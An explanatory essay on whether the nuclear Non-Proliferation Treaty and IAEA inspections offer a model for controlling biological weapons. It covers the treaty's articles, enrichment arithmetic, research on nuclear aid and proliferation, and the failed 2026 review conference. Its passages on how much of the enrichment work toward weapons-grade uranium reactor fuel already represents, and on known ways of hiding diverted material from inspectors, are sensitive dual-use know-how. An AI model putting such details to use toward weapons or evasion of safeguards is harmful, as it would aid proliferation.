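# Nuclear Non-Proliferation as a Model for Governing Dangerous Biotechnology

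## The two technologies and the comparison between them

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since 1970 it has relied mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), together with international inspectors and agreements among the countries that export nuclear equipment. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Could governments copy the system that kept the number near nine and use it to stop people from turning biology into a weapon?

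Nine states have nuclear weapons, a small number by the expectations of the early 1960s. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and could imagine 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012) by the retired US general Robert Gard. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists the nine as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and estimates that they hold about 12,187 warheads in total.

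The treaty's contribution to this difference is hard to measure. Kennedy was voicing a fear, and many of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb very badly. Diplomatic pressure, security guarantees and intelligence work helped too, as the security scholar Christopher Chyba noted in *Toward Biological Security* (2002). The system is also under strain. The NPT's 2026 review conference, a periodic meeting where members assess the treaty, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, and in November Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

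The NPT allows five "nuclear-weapon states" (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) to keep their arsenals for now. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) explains that these are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons, keep the right to nuclear energy, and open their civilian nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

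The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for every member, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five members from its ban on nuclear weapons. The BWC has no inspectors.

### From uranium ore to used fuel

Nuclear power plants and uranium bombs both get their energy from nuclear fission. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, gives off energy and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

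The fuel cycle is the series of steps that takes uranium from the mine to the reactor and then manages the used fuel. Miners dig up the ore, and a mill extracts the uranium from it. A conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235 using centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that exploit the slight difference in weight between uranium-235 and uranium-238 atoms. Each centrifuge raises the share only a little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. A factory makes the enriched uranium into fuel, which spends about three years in a reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* calls the steps before the reactor the "front end" and the steps after it the "back end".

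At the back end of the fuel cycle, a country can treat the used fuel as waste or reprocess it. While the fuel is in the reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates that plutonium from the rest of the used fuel, so that it can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

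A country that wants a bomb therefore needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, and as low-enriched otherwise. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, judges reprocessing to be more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

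Most of the work of enriching uranium to the weapons-grade level of 93% is already done by the time it reaches 5%, as Holdren shows with a short calculation. The 20% line can make fuel at 5% seem further from weapons grade than it is, and the fuel looks only about one-twentieth of the way there.

Enrichment splits a batch of uranium into two streams, a product richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream poorer in it. Since no uranium disappears, the amount of raw material needed for each kilogram of product follows from three percentages:

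feed ÷ product = (product share − waste share) ÷ (feed share − waste share)

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and an enrichment plant typically leaves 0.3% in the waste. At those levels, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel requires (5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3) = 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, and a kilogram of 93% uranium requires about 232 kilograms.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of the two kinds of atom the plant must do. The figure depends only on the percentages, so it is the same whatever the quality of the centrifuges. On Holdren's assumptions, a kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.29 SWU.

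Suppose a country makes one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium in two stages, enriching to reactor fuel first. The second stage needs 19.7 kilograms of this 5% fuel, which takes 19.7 × 7.29 = 143.6 SWU to make. Enriching that fuel to 93% takes only another 58 SWU.

| Stage | Uranium still in the process | Work done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 232 kg | 0 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 5% | 19.7 kg | 143.6 SWU (71%) |
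| Weapons-grade, 93% | 1 kg | 201.6 SWU (100%) |

As the middle column shows, the plant has already removed about 212 of the original 232 kilograms, nearly all of it unwanted uranium-238, by the time the uranium reaches 5%. Under 20 kilograms remain, so the rest of the enrichment takes little work even though the percentage still has far to rise. On the same assumptions, enriching to 4% takes about two-thirds of the total work. Published figures vary a little because plants leave different amounts of uranium-235 in their waste. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, for example, gives 7.9 SWU for a kilogram of 5% fuel when the waste contains 0.25%.

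Holdren estimates that a large power reactor needs the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges, and that the same machines could enrich enough uranium for something like 15 to 30 simple bombs a year. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. An enrichment plant is dual-use in a very strong sense, which is awkward for inspectors, because its owner could switch purposes without building a different kind of machine.

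There are few enrichment plants. The World Nuclear Association counted 61.5 million SWU of yearly commercial capacity for 2022, and four companies held 61.4 million of it: Rosatom of Russia, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco, CNNC of China and Orano of France. India, Pakistan and Iran had small plants that did not sell on the world market. Enrichment is expensive to start, and governments guard the technology closely, which deters newcomers.

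Arms control specialists look for a chokepoint, a step or material that every route to a weapon requires and that outsiders can monitor or withhold. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is the production of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Chyba attributed much of the success of nuclear inspections to it, because the plants are large and hard to hide. This control is not complete. Iraq made real progress on enrichment while it was an NPT member under IAEA inspection, and a thief who steals weapons-grade material does not need to produce it.

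### Pathogens, toxins and made-to-order DNA

Biological weapons are made from pathogens or toxins. Pathogens are bacteria, viruses and other microbes that cause disease, such as the anthrax bacterium or the smallpox virus. Toxins are poisons that organisms produce, such as botulinum toxin, which comes from a common soil bacterium. Toxins do not reproduce, so an attacker would need to obtain the full amount for the attack. Pathogens do reproduce, which makes them very different from uranium, every gram of which somebody has to enrich. A contagious pathogen can also spread from its first victims to people the attacker never reached.

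Genetic engineering means deliberately changing an organism's DNA, the molecule that carries its inherited instructions. For example, drug companies make the insulin that people with diabetes inject by growing bacteria that carry the human insulin gene. DNA synthesis means making DNA chemically from a written sequence, without copying it from an organism. A researcher typically sends the sequence to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and ships it back.

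Biotechnology has advanced quickly. The speed of DNA synthesis rose more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000, according to Chyba's 2006 article *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York finished building a polio virus from purchased chemicals, after three years of work. A year later another American group made a virus of similar length in two weeks. By 2005 scientists had sequenced the full genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and others had used the sequence to recreate the virus and study it in mice.

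These experiments had legitimate purposes, but they also mean that eradicating a disease no longer guarantees that its virus is gone for good, because a skilled laboratory could rebuild it. The published sequence of a virus gives a sufficiently capable laboratory a large part of what it needs to make the virus, whereas someone with a complete set of bomb drawings still has to obtain the uranium.

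Medicine, farming and biological weapons programmes draw on the same organisms because, as Chyba points out, the agents that states have put into weapons originally came from natural outbreaks. Anthrax is a disease of livestock, so vets and agricultural laboratories have good reason to keep and study it. The anthrax strain in the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 was common in eastern Texas, and American and British government institutes had sent samples of it to about a dozen laboratories for research. Botulinum toxin, among the most poisonous substances known, is also a standard treatment for muscle spasms.

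The equipment for civilian and weapons work overlaps just as much. Growing bacteria in quantity takes a fermenter, a tank that keeps them warm and fed. Pharmaceutical companies, biotechnology firms and breweries all own fermenters. Many vaccine makers have to grow the very pathogen that their vaccine protects against. Genetic engineering is used in farming as well as medicine. Chyba reports that Chinese regulators allowed field trials of over 250 genetically modified organisms, including crops and livestock, in the late 1990s.

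The term "dual-use" covers far more in biology than in nuclear technology. The worrying overlap between peaceful and harmful uses of nuclear technology is mostly limited to a few kinds of facility and the materials they make. In biology, it extends to ordinary laboratory equipment, samples in hospital and veterinary collections, and knowledge, since a paper explaining why a virus is dangerous may help someone make a virus more dangerous.

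Biological weapons are still hard to make. Turning a pathogen into something that can infect many people at once has defeated well-funded groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put a lot of money and scientific effort into anthrax, sprayed it over Tokyo several times in 1993, and harmed nobody. But the obstacle was skill, which inspectors cannot count or lock up as they can uranium. A contagious agent also might not need such elaborate preparation.

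### Annan's comparison and Chyba's warning

The best-known statement of the parallel is in *Uniting against terrorism*, a report of 27 April 2006 by Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. Annan described an attack with a biological weapon as the most important terrorist threat that governments were neglecting. He compared the moment to the 1950s, when scientists and diplomats set out to secure the benefits of nuclear power while limiting its dangers. That effort produced the IAEA and eventually the NPT. Annan wrote that biotechnology called for an "equally ambitious" approach.

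Annan took the 1950s as a standard of ambition but borrowed very little of the design. He wrote in the same passage that the answer for biology would look very different because "Biotechnology is not like nuclear technology." Tens of thousands of laboratories would soon be operating worldwide, he argued, and even students in small ones would be able to manipulate genes. Annan expected the fight against misuse to resemble the fight against cybercrime more than the control of nuclear material. He supported a stronger BWC but thought of it as a treaty about states, which left individuals and terrorist groups largely to other measures. He proposed a forum in which governments, industry, scientists, and public health and security officials would work out a common programme from the bottom up.

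Chyba had objected to the parallel four years earlier, in a 2002 article written after the anthrax letters. He complained that "misplaced analogies" to nuclear and chemical weapons had distorted thinking about biological security, and he urged policymakers to abandon most of them. Governments, he argued, would have to rely more on defence, above all public health, because the materials and know-how were already too widespread for nuclear-style controls to work. He and Annan hardly differ on the facts about biotechnology, but they disagree over whether the nuclear precedent is still useful as inspiration when so few of its mechanisms fit.

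When Chyba took up Annan's call in 2006, he agreed that the world needed something ambitious, but he saw no reason to build biological controls around a bargain like the NPT's, between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that agree to do without them. He reasoned that the BWC allows no country to have biological weapons, and that every country gains from controlling epidemics.

Annan kept pressing the idea for the rest of the year. In September the UN General Assembly adopted a counter-terrorism strategy that called on states to ensure that terrorists do not exploit advances in biotechnology, according to UNODA's *United Nations Counter-Terrorism-Strategy*. On 18 November, in his *Address of the Secretary-General on Accepting the Max Schmidheiny Freedom Prize* in St. Gallen, Switzerland, Annan repeated the comparison with the 1950s and said that the world had no international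 system of safeguards for the risks of biological research. Two days later he told BWC members in Geneva that disarmament and non-proliferation "in the traditional sense" were necessary, but that they also had to deal with terrorism and crime by groups and individuals, according to UN News' *Annan calls for strategy to prevent biological weapons falling into terrorists' hands* (2006). On 13 December he brought scientists, companies and officials together in New York to discuss the forum (*Meeting on Biotechnology and Human Security*, 2006). His term as Secretary-General ended on 31 December.

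## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of access for restraint

The nuclear effort that Annan admired began on 8 December 1953 with a speech by President Dwight Eisenhower to the UN General Assembly. He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal, later called "Atoms for Peace", reversed American policy. Since 1946 US law had kept most nuclear knowledge secret, even from the British, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

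American officials already knew that sharing nuclear technology was dangerous. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had advised the US Secretary of State that nuclear weapons and nuclear energy needed the same industry and technology, as Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). But by 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and secrecy offered less protection each year, while sharing gave the United States something to trade. In December 1957 the president's National Security Council argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The IAEA, which had opened earlier that year, grew into an inspectorate and a provider of technical help, and never became the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

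Countries first made these trades through bilateral agreements. For example, a supplier provided a research reactor, and the recipient promised to use it peacefully. The promise covered only that reactor, so the recipient was still free to build a bomb some other way. Under the NPT, the promise covered the whole country. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva in August 1967. The non-nuclear countries, notably Mexico, then bargained for stronger commitments on technology sharing and disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

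### What the articles require

The treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has only eleven articles, several of them a single paragraph.

Article I of the NPT bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody, and from helping or encouraging any other country to get them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. The United States keeps nuclear bombs on the territory of some European allies, whose governments consider this lawful because American forces keep control of the weapons in peacetime. Other members disagree. Article I forbids only the five nuclear-weapon states to help others towards a bomb, so on a literal reading, a non-nuclear member that passed weapon designs to another non-nuclear country would break neither article.

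The 1967 cut-off date in Article IX of the NPT limits the list of nuclear-weapon states to five, so India, Pakistan and Israel could join the treaty only by giving up their weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which Article VIII makes nearly impossible. A majority of all members must approve it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Even then, the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

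Under Article III of the NPT, each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. It must open negotiations by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of those talks. The article also bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made to produce or process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept inspection, though all of them have voluntarily offered some civilian sites for it. Article III also requires that safeguards avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

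Article IV of the NPT sets out what members receive in return for restraint. It recognises their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they comply with Articles I and II. Members must also "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard to developing countries, but no supplier has to sell any particular item. The article never mentions enrichment or reprocessing. Miller reads the right as one that can extend to both, and cites critics who call this a "giant loophole". They have reason to worry, because a member that makes its own reactor fuel at 5% uranium-235 can lawfully do about 71% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, under inspection, and still have the option of leaving the treaty. Much of the dispute over Iran concerns how far the Article IV right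 extends.

Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear blasts to dig canals and release natural gas, and countries that gave up the bomb wanted to be sure they would not miss out. The United States and the Soviet Union both experimented with the idea and later gave it up, so the provision is now outdated.

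Article VI of the NPT commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or target number of warheads and does not provide for inspections. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that members must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion. The opinion clarified the obligation but did not make it easier to enforce.

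| Members | What they undertake in the NPT | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear-weapon states | To have no nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards (Article III) | Access to civilian nuclear technology (Article IV), a promise of disarmament talks (Article VI), and some confidence that their neighbours are not building a bomb |
| Nuclear-weapon states | Not to spread the weapons (Article I), to share civilian technology (Article IV) and to negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | Acceptance of their arsenals for now, and fewer nuclear rivals |

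The treaty defines what one side owes more precisely than what the other owes. An inspector can measure a plant's plutonium and compare the result with its records, but nobody can measure whether a government negotiated in good faith or shared technology to the fullest possible extent.

### Permanence and exit under Article X of the NPT

Article X of the NPT left the treaty's duration to a conference after 25 years, at which a majority could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. That conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 and decided, without a vote, to extend the treaty indefinitely. In the same package, the non-nuclear countries obtained a set of disarmament principles, a promise of more serious reviews and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

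When the non-nuclear-weapon states agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely, they gave up a source of pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. If the treaty had instead been renewed for a series of fixed terms, they could have asked at each renewal what the nuclear-weapon states had done under Article VI, which commits parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. After 1995 they could still complain at review conferences or leave the treaty.

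The NPT is legally easy to leave. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The withdrawing country decides for itself whether the events justify leaving, and no other body has the power to refuse the withdrawal.

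North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, had a bad record as a member from the start. According to Miller, it started work on a plutonium-producing reactor in 1980. American intelligence noticed the site in 1982 and identified the type of reactor two years later. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not declare its reactors to the IAEA until 1992, long after the eighteen months that Article III allows for a safeguards agreement. Once inspectors could examine the evidence, the IAEA concluded that the country had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

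The IAEA asked for access to more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the period ended. Under an agreement with the United States the following year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor and less suited to making bomb material. An international consortium began building a reactor in 2002 and stopped in 2003. By then the agreement had collapsed, after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its 1993 notice and declared that it had to wait only the one remaining day. It exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006.

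The other members have never formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. One summary, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), counts 188 members, excluding North Korea. The case also shows a weakness in the exchange, because a country that makes little use of what the treaty offers has little to lose by withdrawing. North Korea never had a working nuclear power industry, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines running to its reactors.

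### Bargain or cartel

Diplomats usually call the NPT a bargain, and the Carnegie Endowment used the word in the title of *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000). People do not always mean the same trade by it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the grand bargain as a promise by non-nuclear states to forgo weapons in return for progress on disarmament, and does not mention reactors. Others treat access to civilian nuclear technology as the main benefit. In both versions, most countries comply because they get something in return.

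Some scholars think the treaty works more like a cartel, in which the countries that already have nuclear weapons agree to keep them from everyone else. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted no new nuclear powers, wrote a treaty to prevent them, and pressed their allies to sign, offering technology and disarmament as secondary inducements.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argued that each account is incomplete and that the two arrangements depend on each other. In their formal game, most countries would like a bomb but would prefer a world where few others have one, so they hold back if they expect others to. A handful want a bomb regardless. If nobody stops these countries, their neighbours lose confidence and reconsider, so somebody has to coerce them, which costs money and strains alliances. During the Cold War neither superpower wanted to do this alone while the other stood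 aside and gained from the quarrel. Each would police the spread of weapons only if the other did too, so they colluded. But they had the means to coerce only a few countries, so the arrangement depended on voluntary compliance by the rest.

Coe and Vaynman supported this with archival evidence on how the superpowers negotiated the treaty and data on how they reacted to countries that failed to join or comply. They concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

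Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the superpowers began to cooperate has drawn more doubt. They traced it to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argued that the Soviet leadership worried mainly about West Germany, and that the larger cause was the growing ability of Soviet missiles to strike the United States. Before then, Washington could risk sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies to bind them together. Afterwards, especially following the crises over Berlin and Cuba, it wanted as few countries as possible to be able to use them.

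If Nuti is right, the treaty owes much to a temporary phase of the arms race. In the same forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asked what would happen once the United States could no longer bear the burden of enforcement, or if China did not share the Soviet Union's interest in it. Enforcement was inconsistent even at its height. The historian Hal Brands cited Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

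The argument matters to anyone who hopes to copy the treaty, because negotiators can reproduce an exchange of access for restraint but cannot create two superpowers willing to punish the few who cheat. The exchange may still do more than make the treaty attractive. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have judged that most states could in time build a nuclear weapon given strong enough political reasons, so anything that weakens those reasons is useful. But the access offered as a reward also teaches countries skills they would need for a bomb.

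### Does access spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, especially when they also faced a threat to their security. Even help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, was associated with a higher likelihood of a weapons programme. Trained people and working laboratories make a bomb easier to attempt, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to try.

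A country that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so the aid may be a result of its weapons ambitions rather than their cause. Fuhrmann added case studies of India and Pakistan to show how aid had contributed to weapons programmes, but they do not entirely rule this out.

Suppliers' motives also fit poorly with the bargain theory. In a separate study of the same kind of agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries gave nuclear help mainly to strengthen allies, to cultivate the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little support for rival explanations. Suppliers seem to have granted access largely to serve their foreign policy, whereas Article IV of the NPT presents it as something every compliant member earns.

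Other studies examined particular kinds of help. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) linked the spread of weapons to what he called sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives member countries equipment, training and expert advice. Most of that help has nothing to do with making nuclear material, but they found that countries receiving aid related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA, which also carries out the treaty's inspections, may therefore be contributing to proliferation through its own assistance.

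Miller replied to this line of work in a 2017 study, objecting that cooperation agreements are a poor stand-in for nuclear power. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to power reactors but never begun to build one. Miller counted reactors instead. He treated each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation (Japan in 1975, for example) and checked whether a weapons programme began the following year. The numbers of programmes in the table below are calculated from his percentages.

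| Situation in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The top two rows show no sign that a working reactor leads to a bomb. In the bottom two, countries with a reactor finished or on the way started weapons programmes more than twice as often as the others. If the true rates were the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

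Rich industrial countries are more likely to have power reactors and more able to build bombs, so Miller then ran nine logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others fixed. Nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of starting a weapons programme in seven of the nine, and none of the nine effects could be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% standard. The one result that came close depended heavily on Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Leaving Iran out lowered the estimated odds for countries with energy programmes from about 2.7 times those of other countries to about 2.1 times, which was no longer close to significant. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the figure was 1.4. Industrial capacity, by comparison, multiplied the odds by about 7.

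Miller also asked whether a nuclear energy programme helped countries that had already decided to seek a bomb. Of nine countries with an energy programme, four succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa). Of eight without one, three succeeded (China, Israel and North Korea). These samples are so small that one debatable case can change the result considerably. Counting North Korea as a country with an energy programme, because of the reactors it was promised, would change the success rates from 44% and about 38% to 50% and about 29%.

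Miller's figures on which countries start a weapons programme rest on only fifteen cases over almost half a century, and those on which ones succeed rest on seventeen. Miller admits that his tests have limited power to detect a real effect, and a 40% increase in the odds would not be trivial if it were real. His data are stronger evidence against the simpler claim that power stations are a common first step to the bomb. Twenty-eight countries, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine, built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Argentina was the only country where a power reactor was running before a weapons programme began, and historians disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

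He offers two reasons why nuclear energy might restrain a country. It draws attention, because a power programme buys from foreign firms, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can watch and usually comes with safeguards. It also gives most countries something to lose if suppliers cut them off. When he wrote, thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power programmes, and only twelve made fuel for the most common kind of reactor. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme may therefore do better without a power industry. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq pursued uranium enrichment instead, mostly unnoticed.

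Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they measured different things. Training and research reactors spread skills but create little dependence on the supplier. A nuclear power industry needs fuel, parts and foreign partners for decades, which gives outsiders leverage. In Miller's account, this continuing dependence restrains countries more than the gift of knowledge does. That is a warning for biology, where much of the help countries could offer each other is training and know-how, which a recipient keeps even if the supplier later regrets sharing it.

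None of these studies tests the treaty itself. Simply comparing members with non-members overstates its effect, since countries with no interest in a bomb lose little by joining. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for how inclined each country already was to join, and still found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their adjustment relies on an estimate of that inclination, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing the two groups could also understate the treaty's benefit because, if Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty reassures countries by restraining their rivals, and some of that reassurance reaches non-members too.

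### The 2026 Review Conference

Under Article VIII of the NPT, members hold a review conference about every five years, where they try to agree on a final document by consensus. The document changes no one's legal obligations, but it records how members understand the treaty and what they plan to do next. They last agreed on one in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

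The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had circulated a draft early and cut it from thirteen pages to eight to try to reach agreement. At the end, countries still disagreed over a paragraph on compliance, which closed with "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the draft forward, so no country had to block it in public. The United States then proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

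Iran was the immediate cause, but the draft had already lost much of its support. An early version said that the treaty's indefinite extension, which the non-nuclear countries had conceded in 1995, did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Later versions left this out. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The final draft only called on them to hold a "constructive dialogue" that might help with arms control later.

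New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February without a replacement. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its obligations under Article VI of the NPT. The other members did keep language supporting the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions, despite American opposition.

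The bargain and cartel theories both help to explain what happened. The five nuclear-weapon states still cooperated to protect their own weapons, but they no longer cooperated reliably against countries seeking new ones. Russia pushed to remove a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, and the conference president dropped it. Chatham House contrasts this with 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq.

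It is debatable how much the lack of a final document matters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, stressed that members' legal obligations remain in force, and inspections do not depend on a final document. But she also told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep honoring their promises if the five did not honor theirs. Elbahtimy, who attended the conference, thinks it "self-soothing" to say that reviews can fail without harm, because a treaty's authority depends on its members continuing to invest in it (*The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). The three failures arose from disputes over disarmament, wars and particular countries' conduct, on which the NPT's promises are much less precise than on inspection. None arose from a dispute over reactor sales or technical aid. The Netherlands and several other countries proposed bringing the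 next review forward to 2030, but too few members supported the idea, and the review will be held in 2031.

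## How nuclear inspections work, and the case of Iran

The IAEA carries out most of its inspections under the agreements that Article III of the NPT requires, known in their standard form as comprehensive safeguards agreements. About 275 inspectors do most of the fieldwork, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's bulletin. They cannot guard all of these places, so they work much like auditors, comparing a country's records with what they can measure.

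### Declarations, accounts, seals and samples

A country begins by listing its nuclear material and describing each plant that handles it, including the layout, the quantities and the route the material takes through the building. Inspectors visit each plant to check that it matches the description. Full safeguards start once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so the standard agreement leaves out mines and ore mills.

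Inspectors then check the accounts for each part of the plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

At a power reactor, the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, and the difference between their count and the plant's records should be zero. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases rarely get zero, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A country could remove a little at a time and hide the loss within the measurement error. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists this among the known methods of concealment, along with using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant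 for the day of the inspection.

Balancing the books in this way works for uranium but would not work for bacteria, which multiply.

To make cheating harder, inspectors put seals on containers and equipment and leave cameras running between visits. If a seal is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again. In 2021 they checked about 27,900 seals.

Inspectors also use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces inside buildings and send the dust to laboratories that can identify a few microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Particles more highly enriched than anything the country has declared suggest undeclared work, though their origin still has to be explained. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for explosive tests. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium, according to SIPRI's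 *Verifying nuclear disarmament* (2023).

### Significant quantities and timely detection

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss. For the amount, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For the timing, it estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The last column of the table below comes from IAEA training material.

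| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
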